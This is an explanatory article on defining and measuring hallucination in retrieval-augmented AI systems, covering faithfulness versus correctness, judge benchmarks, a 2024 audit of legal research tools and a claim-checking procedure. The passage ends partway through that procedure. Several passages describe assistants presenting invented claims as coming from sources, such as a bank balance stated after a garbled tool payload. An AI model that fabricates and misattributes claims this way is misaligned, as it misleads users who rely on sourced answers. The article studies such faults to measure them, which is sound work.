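# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented systems: defining and measuring claims that the retrieved sources do not contain

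## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and what does hallucination mean in one?

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model connected to a search engine, a database or some other tool, so that it can answer from material fetched when a question is asked as well as from what it learned in training. A model's own knowledge stops growing when training ends, and Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, list this limit first among the reasons for adding outside sources. Retrieval can supply information that was not in the training data, such as last week's news or a particular customer's account, and it gives the reader sources to check the answer against.

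That check sometimes finds a sentence by the model that seems to report the fetched material but makes a claim the material does not contain. People call this hallucination, but they also use the word for several other faults, so what a study counts depends on which meaning the researchers use.

### Passages in the prompt, tools on call

The name and the basic design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned every passage into a list of numbers, and another turned the user's question into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, and the system kept the few passages that scored highest. A text-writing model called BART then read the question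 joined to a passage and wrote the answer. For a question x, the probability of an answer y is a weighted sum over the passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The weight p(z | x) grows with the passage's score, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that BART writes y after reading x and z. The formula does not require y to be based on z. Simple systems still search once, put the passages into the prompt (the text a model reads before it writes), and then generate.

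A model with tools decides for itself what to look up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) breaks the exchange into steps. The model reads the user's question, the operator's standing instructions and a list of available tools. It selects a tool and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments. The tool returns a payload, the data produced by that one call, and the model writes its answer with the payload in its context. For example, if a user asked a bank's assistant for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, the assistant would call the account service with that number, receive a short structured record containing a status and a value, and state the value in a sentence.

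Many current systems repeat this loop, with later searches depending on earlier results. In the formal model that Mishra and colleagues give, each step adds an entry to a working memory, and the final answer draws on all the entries. An entry may be something a tool returned or an intermediate conclusion that the language model wrote itself. Anyone judging hallucination has to keep these two kinds of entry apart, because a guess the model wrote at an earlier step is not evidence for the same guess later. The retrieved record is everything that search, databases or other tools returned to the model while it was producing one answer, excluding the model's own notes.

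A model can also always draw on its training. Lewis and colleagues call this parametric memory, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two of their results show how easily it mixes with retrieved text. On a standard set of factual questions, their system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. A system that only copies from passages would score zero. They counted this as a strength, though some of those answers may have come more from clues in the passages than from memory. The second result is smaller but clearer. When the system wrote a quiz clue naming two novels, one passage strongly influenced the start of each title, and after that no passage mattered much more than another. Given the words "The Sun", BART completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* without any retrieval. A reader of the finished clue could not tell which words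 came from the passages and which from memory.

That is harmless for famous novels. But a model cannot have learned a stranger's bank balance in training, so if it gives a figure that is missing from the payload, it has invented it. Sethi and colleagues made every account and value in their tests fictional, so that a model could not answer correctly from memory.

### How the word changed its meaning

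In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus. Computer scientists first used the word for a useful technique. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces this use to image work from 2000, in which a program "hallucinated" extra pixels to sharpen a blurred picture. Translation researchers later used the word for a fault. Of the definitions collected in the paper, one from 2017 describes output that is fluent but unrelated to the input, and one from 2018 describes translations wholly detached from the source.

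Research on summarisation made the definition of hallucination more exact. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document, but allows paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a single definition for summarisation, dialogue, translation and other tasks, calling hallucination content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Apart from the clause about nonsense, this definition compares the output only with its source, so a true sentence can still be a hallucination.

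Ji and colleagues had already noticed a weakness in this definition. Work on question answering tended to treat world knowledge as the source, which makes "unfaithful" mean the same as "false". Chatbots then made this the normal case, since most people type a question without attaching a document. By 2023 Merriam-Webster was defining hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm, which Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quote as the popular meaning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also describes hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". Its opening example is a model that, with no document to draw on, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts.

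To measure how much definitions of hallucination vary, Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for the years 2013 to October 2023. They narrowed 3,753 hits to 333 records that define the term or adopt a definition from another paper. They found no consistent meaning and some contradictory ones. Few of the definitions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 came from outside computer science. Of the 333 records, 88 concern academia and 82 health, compared with 19 for summarisation and 4 for translation, the tasks in which the source-based sense developed. These proportions are rough, because the search terms differed between databases and the team cut some 17,000 Google Scholar hits to 89 by requiring exact phrases. The general finding that definitions are inconsistent still looks sound. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a separate audit of 103 language-processing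 papers and 171 practitioners, which also found that definitions shift.

The popular sense of "hallucination", a confident or plausible error, is not standard among specialists. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it that way.

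Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example of how researchers can label the same reply differently. A model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might well call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open-ended questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that a definition must name its reference, which determines what counts as true, and include a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. In their retrieval example, the retrieved documents take precedence over the model's memory.

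### Conflicts and baseless additions

Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Suppose the source reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the source, so the hallucination is intrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as an added statement that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. In a retrieval-augmented system, an intrinsic hallucination is a conflict with the retrieved record, and an extrinsic one is a baseless addition to it.

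The plainer names are useful because papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Maynez and colleagues used "intrinsic" for any misuse of the document's own material, such as a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article mentions him only as a likely candidate. The article does not deny that Khan had once been mayor, so the same error looks extrinsic on the wording of Ji and colleagues. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which also has Ji as a lead author, differs much more. It uses "intrinsic" for anything inconsistent with the input, whether contradicted or merely unsupported, and "extrinsic" for anything inconsistent with the model's training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic errors as departures from training data "or reality", while the survey *Large Language Models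 Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older source-based definitions. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" published in 2025 may therefore have nothing to do with retrieval.

Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count an answer as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. If a model invents a population for the fictional country of Freedonia and the retrieved document gives none, they mark the claim unknown. Such baseless additions would therefore not count as hallucinations, which is hard to accept when the user asked only to learn what the documents contain.

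### Claim, support, entailment, kappa

An answer can be partly right and partly wrong, so researchers usually judge it claim by claim. A claim is one checkable statement, worded so that it makes sense alone. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split an assistant's one-sentence reply about a free trial into five claims: the policy applies to all users; users need no verification; the trial lasts 14 days; verified new users can get one seven-day extension; and the trial includes priority email support.

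A text supports a claim when a reader could fairly say "according to this text, the claim holds". The retrieved policy gives the trial's length as 14 days, so it supports that claim. It also supports the claim about the extension, but only if the reader combines three sentences: one restricts the extension to the free-trial plan, another restricts eligibility to new users who verify their identity, and a third grants eligible users one extension of seven days. The policy contradicts the claims about all users and about verification, so those claims are conflicts. It contains nothing on email support, so that claim is a baseless addition. This three-way division predates the current popularity of retrieval-augmented systems. Lewis and colleagues tested theirs on a fact-checking task with the labels supports, refutes and not enough info.

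Many automatic checkers use entailment, a stricter notion from logic and linguistics, as a proxy for support. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The free trial lasts 14 days" entails "the free trial lasts more than a week", contradicts "the free trial lasts a month", and neither entails nor contradicts "the free trial is popular". Ordinary readers fill in obvious background, so they accept some claims that the source does not strictly entail, and borderline claims tend to be of this kind.

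Because the border is soft, two people labelling the same claims will sometimes differ, and the share of labels on which they agree can flatter them. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each person uses each label, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims, each marks 90 as supported, and they agree on 86. Random labeling in those proportions would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims, so kappa is only 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. Sethi and colleagues compared a language model's labels with a human's and report 94.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.89. These figures imply that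 chance would have produced agreement on roughly half the items, so the observed agreement is well above chance, though the validation sample held only 30 responses.

### The fault in two conditions

A retrieval-augmented system hallucinates when its answer presents a claim as coming from a source, but the material it retrieved from that source does not contain the claim.

The bank assistant example illustrates both conditions. Sethi and colleagues imagine that the account service reports success but returns the garbled value "#Zx!!", and the assistant then tells the customer, "The current balance is $4,182.30." The sentence cites no source, but in that setting it implies that the figure came from the account service. The service is therefore the purported source, and its payload does not contain that figure.

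The condition about presentation makes this definition narrower than unfaithfulness as Ji and colleagues define it. Suppose the assistant in the free-trial case had written that trials of this kind often include email support, but that the policy does not mention it. The remark about other trials would still be a baseless addition, but it would not be a hallucination in the present sense, because the assistant did not present it as policy. In another respect the definition is broader, because it includes answers that credit one document with a claim that only another retrieved document contains. The retrieved documents may support every claim in such an answer, but the answer is still wrong about where the information came from.

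## How does faithfulness to the retrieved text differ from being true?

A claim is faithful if it matches the retrieved text and factually correct if it matches the world. An answer can report its sources exactly and still be wrong because they contain mistakes, or it can be right about something they never mention.

### Four combinations

Suppose a user asks about J. D. Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye*, and the search returns a single web page. The page names Holden Caulfield as the main character. Through a misprint it dates the novel to 1961, when the real year is 1951, and it contains nothing about where Salinger was born. A model that has read this page could make claims of all four kinds:

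| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the claim** | The main character is Holden Caulfield. | The novel came out in 1961. |
| **The page does not support the claim** | Salinger was born in New York. The novel came out in 1951. | Salinger was born in Boston. |

The claim about 1961 faithfully repeats a mistake in the source, so a reader who checked it against the page would find nothing wrong. Of the two true claims without support, the birthplace is a baseless addition, and the year 1951 is a conflict because the page gives another year. The conflict corrects the source here, although it sounds like a worse fault than the addition.

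*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats every factual error as unfaithful content, "assuming accurate context". If everything in the retrieved text is true, whatever follows from it is also true, so a false claim cannot have support and a faithfulness check will catch it. If the retrieved text contains a mistake, the check misses any error that the model copies from it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) lists this among the limits of its checker, RT4CHART. Because RT4CHART compares an answer only with the retrieved text, it may flag true statements as baseless and miss errors that wrong passages consistently support. Its designers chose this deliberately because they wanted a tool for auditing retrieval systems.

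Mistaken sources are a routine problem in law, where old decisions stay in the database after a higher court has overruled them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an audit of AI tools for legal research, describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's legal research assistant. The assistant gave the "undue burden" standard as the current test for abortion regulations and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that decision's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

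Some researchers treat repeating a false claim from the retrieved text as the fault to detect. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in the context and labelled an answer as faulty if it adopted the planted claim. Under a strict faithfulness label, that answer would pass, and an answer that restored the original value from memory would fail. The judges in that test, which were language models prompted to label answers, almost never flagged answers that restored the original value.

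Models also often make true claims that the retrieved text does not support. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that labels each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer. In some of these, the model skipped the text and used a remembered fact that happened to match. In others, it noticed and corrected an earlier error, so the 49.5% does not measure reliance on memory alone. A correct final answer is still weak evidence that the model read the text faithfully.

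A whole answer can also be faithful without being correct if it omits the information asked for. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants that answer questions about company documents, scores faithfulness and correctness separately. An assistant that admits its evidence is incomplete can be faithful and still lose the mark for correctness if the question had an answer. Another assistant can earn that mark by giving the expected value, even if it adds unsupported claims.

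*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of questions about places, uses categories similar to those in the table above. The model receives a written brief on a location, and each claim in its answer gets one of four labels: "brief-true", "brief-false", "recall" for correct outside knowledge, and "hallucination" for outside content that is false, unverifiable or contrary to the brief. These labels distinguish a model that uses the brief accurately but has poor outside knowledge from one with the opposite problem, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do. But the scheme has no label for errors in the brief itself, because "brief-false" covers only misreadings of it. If the brief contains a wrong figure, a claim that repeats it is labeled "brief-true", while a claim that corrects it from memory is labeled "hallucination".

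### Two formulas

Benchmarks for hallucination detectors often leave it unclear whether they check answers against the retrieved text or against the facts. Their builders usually have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, then use a program to label each answer by comparing it with the reference. Some studies have counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference exceeded 0.3, and others have required 0.5. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) gives a formula for each of the two possible criteria.

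Let a be an answer and R the reference. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for a claim c, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. Each formula returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c with R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific claim c that is false

A specific claim is one about a checkable detail, such as a name, a date or a number.

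The formulas give the same result on most simple answers. If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", both pass "Paris" and flag "Lyon". Both also flag "Paris, founded in 1887", since the date is unsupported and false. The results differ when a correct answer adds something true. One question in the study was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". A model answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The faithfulness formula flags this answer with a 1, because the reference contains nothing about Victoria, and the correctness formula returns 0.

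Passing the second formula requires less than being right. The answer "I am not sure" passes, and so does a vague statement that is wrong but neither contradicts the reference nor contains a false detail.

The second formula also treats the reference as correct. Its first condition flags any claim that contradicts the reference, even a true one. Its second condition, read literally, would catch a false claim that the reference supports. In practice, the annotators started from the reference and consulted other sources only when it did not settle a claim, so they would normally miss an error in the reference. This shortcut is reasonable for a curated set of trivia questions, but web pages returned by a search engine are not curated. If the misprinted page were the reference, annotators using this procedure would flag the correct year, 1951, and accept the misprinted one, 1961.

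### The same answers under two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in nearly equal parts from three public sets to measure how much the choice of criterion matters. TriviaQA contains plain factual questions, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA contains ones that invite common misconceptions. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, which produced 900 answers.

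One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness criterion, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of the 300, a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Kappa was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690. The first annotator marked 72.3% of the HotpotQA answers as hallucinated, compared with about 30% in each of the other two sets.

Seven judges then labelled the same 900 answers. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and it forbade the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt distinguished claims that are absent from the reference from claims that contradict it, and had the judge answer a short series of yes-or-no questions. In the table below, a false alarm is an answer that the judge flagged and the human annotator passed, and a miss is an answer that the judge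 passed and the annotator flagged. The kappas are averages over the three answering models, and the counts are totals. The annotator had passed 499 answers and flagged 401.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: kappa | False alarms / misses | Correctness prompt: kappa | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 381 / 4 | 0.72 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 255 / 15 | 0.72 | 58 / 66 |
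| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 172 / 50 | 0.65 | 65 / 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 84 / 43 | 0.74 | 54 / 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 181 / 61 | 0.57 | 51 / 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 278 / 48 | 0.51 | 95 / 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 216 / 108 | 0.33 | 26 / 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, every judge made more false alarms than misses. GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the answers that the annotator passed, and its kappa on Mistral-7B's answers was 0.02, barely better than chance. The correctness prompt reduced false alarms for all seven judges, but with it Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers.

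The two prompts also differed in layout, so the team tested layout separately with GPT-5-mini. For faithfulness, a short prompt gave a kappa of 0.41 and a structured one 0.31. For correctness, the short prompt gave 0.71 and the structured one 0.74. Kappa therefore depended more on the definition than on the layout. Extending the correctness prompt did not consistently improve results further.

A second experiment tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. The team took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model delete everything except the core answer, without changing or adding a word. Two deletions went wrong, leaving 138 pairs. In these, the average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6, and the share that GPT-5-mini flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. So elaboration explains more than half of these false alarms.

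The tendency is most extreme in an entailment model, a classifier trained to recognise whether one text follows from another. At its standard setting, the study's model flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers. It was given only the reference, which is not enough for such a model to distinguish a true addition from a false one.

These false alarms are errors only by the correctness criterion. A judge told to flag every unsupported claim was right to flag the remark about Victoria. GPT-5.4 may have followed those instructions most closely of the seven judges, and Claude Opus 4.7, which let many additions pass, may have been among those that followed them least. This is a guess because nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, and Valjakka and colleagues leave that comparison to later work. They also report that 258 of the 900 answers were cut off at a length limit, and nearly every labelling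 method agreed less well with the annotator on those.

Valjakka and colleagues confine their conclusion to open-domain questions, asked without a supplied document, where the benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness. They write that faithfulness is often the right target in retrieval and summarisation. The label is ambiguous in retrieval too, but the size of the effect probably does not carry over, because a one-word reference leaves almost any added detail unsupported, whereas several retrieved pages will support many such details.

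### Is a true addition an error?

Researchers have given three answers to this question, and each suits a different promise to the user.

Strict schemes treat any unsupported addition as an error, even if it is true. This suits an assistant whose makers promise that it reports what certain documents contain. By this standard, the assistant in the free-trial case made an error when it added email support to the policy, even if the company does offer it. Annotators also don't need to establish the truth, which may be impossible for a private account or an internal memo. The drawback is that harmless background counts the same as invention, so the labelled collection RAGTruth flags additions that may be true.

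Correctness rubrics accept true claims that the retrieved text does not contain. They suit a general assistant that is meant to give correct answers and uses search to help. If someone asks about the Yarra, it does no harm to add that Melbourne is a state capital, as long as the assistant does not cite a page that lacks that fact.

Some rubrics that accept true additions check only whether they contradict the retrieved text, so they also accept false additions on points the text does not cover. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used such a rule to train models. A response earned a reward of 0 if a checker found any contradiction with retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. The model did not see the documents when writing its response; they were used only for grading. To make the documents more likely to expose an error, the team collected up to ten web pages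 for each prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three. The final tests on long answers instead measured whether evidence supported each claim. By that measure the hallucination rate fell by 39.3%, which suggests that the models had not simply learned to make claims that the documents could not refute.

A rule that counts only contradictions is more misleading when it serves as the final measure. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used the evaluation software DeepEval, which scores faithfulness as the absence of contradictions with the context. Systems that retrieved medical passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902. With no passages, the score rose to 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. The paper calls this result an artefact of the measurement. A developer who had promised users sourced medical answers and relied on this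 score alone would rank the system without sources highest.

The third answer comes from the legal audit by Magesh and colleagues, who judge a response partly by its citation. They first sort responses by correctness. A response is incorrect if it contains any false information, and a refusal if it declines to answer or answers beside the point. They then label each correct response by whether its sources support it. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right. The same answer is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning that does not support the claim, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

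A response counts as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or misgrounded, so even a true statement is a hallucination if it cites a source that does not support it. A true statement with no citation counts as incomplete, on the reasoning that it asserts nothing false. This suits a research tool for lawyers, who need an authority to rely on as well as a right answer.

The resulting rate differs from a rate of unfaithfulness because a false statement counts as a hallucination even when the model took it accurately from a retrieved document. Magesh and colleagues also use "grounded" in a lawyer's sense, to mean based on law that governs the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, they call the response misgrounded, though they acknowledge that a computer scientist might call it grounded. Their definition covers errors in both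 the search and the writing, which is sensible for a product that a firm buys whole.

### The legal research audit of 2024

The audit covered Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. It compared them with GPT-4 answering without any documents. To avoid choosing questions that the tools were likely to fail, Magesh and colleagues publicly registered 202 queries on March 22, 2024. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

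The team ran the queries on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, 2024. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results came out, so the team tested that tool in late May. Three people with legal training scored the responses by hand. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, rescored 48 of the responses and agreed with the original scores on 85.4% of them (kappa = 0.77).

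Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses, meaning both correct and grounded, to 65% of the queries and hallucinated on 17%. AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its responses were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer response has more chances to contain an error. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one query in six, a rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete, and it hallucinated in roughly half of the rest. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

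Two errors described in AI-Assisted Research show that the label "hallucination" covers different kinds of failure. In one, the tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite, so the claim was false and contradicted the source it cited. In the other, the tool stated an exception to a rule about courts of equity and gave no citation. The wording appeared in a Missouri decision listed in the search results below the response, but the state's Supreme Court had overruled that decision on the same issue. A faithfulness check would catch the error about *Robers* but would probably miss the one about equity.

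It is hard to say how often each kind occurred. Magesh and colleagues assigned contributing causes to the hallucinated responses, and a response could have several. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the cases for Lexis+ AI and 20% for AI-Assisted Research, inapplicable authority to 38% and 23%, and reasoning errors to 28% and 61%. Lexis+ AI therefore seems to have gone wrong more often by working from the wrong documents, and AI-Assisted Research by misreading suitable ones. The tools listed the documents they had retrieved but not the passages given to the model, so outsiders could not check how many of the false answers were faithful to those passages.

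Magesh and colleagues deliberately used hard queries to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the vendors had suggested. They say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use.

### The dispute over "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Taken literally, the phrase means only that each link leads to a real document, and by that standard most of the errors in the audit do not count as hallucinations. When asked for notable opinions written by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be hallucination-free in this sense.

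Thomson Reuters was less consistent. One executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined hallucinations in December 2023 as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. The company also told customers that its checks kept answers "grounded in good law". This promises more than faithfulness, because good law is law still in force, and an accurate report of an overruled decision would break the promise. LexisNexis later brought its promise into line with its narrow definition. When it released the second generation of Lexis+ AI, after the audit's test runs, it said it was promising only linked citations free of hallucination, not perfection. The advertisement's wording is fair warning to a careful reader, but a lawyer who skims it will probably expect the linked case to support the sentence beside it.

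The audit's rates describe products from the spring of 2024. Magesh and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, so the figures can look newer than they are. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still said in the present tense that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. A month earlier, LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) praised the study but called it outdated even on publication because it left out newer models and approaches. It also described people who cite the study against vendors in 2026 as "foolish and cringe".

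That objection is right about the numbers, but it does not show that the fault has gone away. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the audit seems to have tested older versions, but it cites a newer court decision, *United States v. Farris*. On April 3, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Westlaw, apparently after August 2025. Because one brief is not enough to calculate a new error rate, someone would have to run a fresh set of queries on the current products and score the answers by hand.

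## How can "it claims a source, but the source does not contain it" become a test?

To apply this definition, a person or program has to identify which source the answer credits for each claim, then check whether the material retrieved from that source supports the claim. The closest published wording seems to come from Magesh and colleagues, whose definition of hallucination includes any answer that "falsely asserts that a source supports a statement". Their version covers only sources that a response cites, and they combine it with a test of whether the answer is true. Ji and colleagues had already observed that hallucinated text "appears to be grounded in the real context provided", but their definition does not require it to appear that way.

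Neither work turns the idea into a full procedure, so the five steps below are a synthesis. Steps one and four follow published methods closely, while steps two, three and five combine pieces from several papers. Nobody has measured how well annotators agree when they use all five together.

The steps use an invented example. A customer asks an online shop's assistant about order 5512. The assistant queries the order database, which returns a payload with three fields: order 5512, status "shipped", and carrier null. Null means the field has no value. The assistant answers: "Our records show order 5512 shipped on 3 May with DHL; parcels usually take two to four days."

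### Step one: split the answer into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for claims that a program extracts from a text. Each claim must be true if the text is true, and each must keep its meaning when read alone. Together, the claims must cover everything checkable in the text and nothing else.

A claim taken out of its text can lose part of its meaning. In one example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a podcast host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulation in an episode about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible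 and check both. If the verdicts differ, they take that as a sign that the short version left out something important.

Lost context can also make a claim too easy to support. In their example, a sentence about Miller, "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", is reduced to the claim that Miller has been described as an architect. Evidence about a building architect named John Miller would then support it. Similarly, if the DHL claim in the shop's answer lost its order number, a record of any order sent with DHL would support it.

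Yu and colleagues keep negation, quantities, times and words such as "may" in each claim. The splitting model receives only the answer, so the retrieved text cannot influence how it words the claims. For this test, a claim must also keep any words that credit a source, such as "our records show". A splitter built for fact-checking can safely drop that phrase because it doesn't affect whether the order shipped, but step two depends on it.

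Some sentences contain no claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating all content as checkable can unfairly penalise a model for examples and hypotheticals. Other sentences have two possible readings. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction tool, discards a sentence if the context does not settle which reading is right, even when parts of the sentence are clear. This is cautious for fact-checking, but an auditor looking for invented details would do better to keep the clear parts.

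Splitting claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can shrink step by step to "California exists", and they leave the size of claims out of their evaluation. A workable rule is to separate two details whenever a source could easily contain one without the other, such as a shipping date and a carrier.

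Splitting a text into claims can hide errors in how the claims fit together. For example, a source may support two passages of a summary separately, while the summary puts the events in the wrong order. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) therefore had annotators judge whole summaries in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A checker who works claim by claim can treat the order of events as another claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a method for checking the logs of AI agents, does this and requires a claim about order to cite exactly two distinct events.

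The shop's answer contains four claims: order 5512 has shipped, it shipped on 3 May, it shipped with DHL, and parcels usually take two to four days.

### Step two: find the purported source

An answer can credit a source with a citation, in words, or by implication.

Citations are the kind of source claim that a program can read most easily. *TRACER* (2026), a method for agents that use tools on images and text, requires every sentence to name a tool output and quote part of it exactly. The model must also label how the sentence relates to the quotation, for instance as compression or inference. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the output, but this does not show that they support the sentence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a valid citation can also end up attached to a different claim. The checker therefore has to record which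 claim each citation belongs to.

When an answer credits a source with words such as "according to the policy", it can be unclear which claims those words cover. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John emphasises the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The remark about mentorship could be John's or the writer's. They treat such a sentence as clear only if a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. In the shop's answer, "our records show" plainly covers the shipping, the date and the carrier. Most readers would probably take the delivery time as a general remark, because it comes after the semicolon and describes what parcels "usually" do.

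Whether an uncited sentence implies a source depends on what the product promises. Magesh and colleagues quote Thomson Reuters's promise that Ask Practical Law AI "only returns information from [this] universe", meaning the company's own collection of legal guides. A customer who reads this will assume that even an uncited sentence comes from the collection. The legal audit does not treat uncited true answers as hallucinations, because they assert nothing false. That reason is less convincing for a product that makes such a promise. Likewise, if the shop tells customers that its assistant answers only from their order records, the remark about delivery times implies a source too.

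A model can disobey an instruction about sources without misleading the user. The experiments in *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which concern tools that fail without an error message, used a standing instruction that every fact must come from a tool call. A model that answers from memory breaks that instruction, but a user who never sees it is misled only if the answer or the product suggests that the facts came from a source. Developers auditing their own system may still want to count every breach, provided they report that they did.

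A model can also misrepresent how directly a claim comes from its source. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts claims into direct tool output, inference, analogy, cited outside sources, reports that nothing was found, and claims with no evidence. The faults Basu planted in test answers included an inference worded as tool output. For example, if a search returns Alice's emails about a deadline, an assistant that writes "Alice seems worried" is presenting its own inference, while one that writes "Alice's emails say she is worried" is attributing to the emails a statement they may not contain.

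### Step three: decide what counts as the source

"Our records" could mean one payload, everything on file about the order, or the whole database. Rashkin and colleagues distinguish a corpus K, such as all of Wikipedia, from P, the parts of it that a system supplies with its statement, such as one paragraph. They require P to support the statement, so support elsewhere in K does not count.

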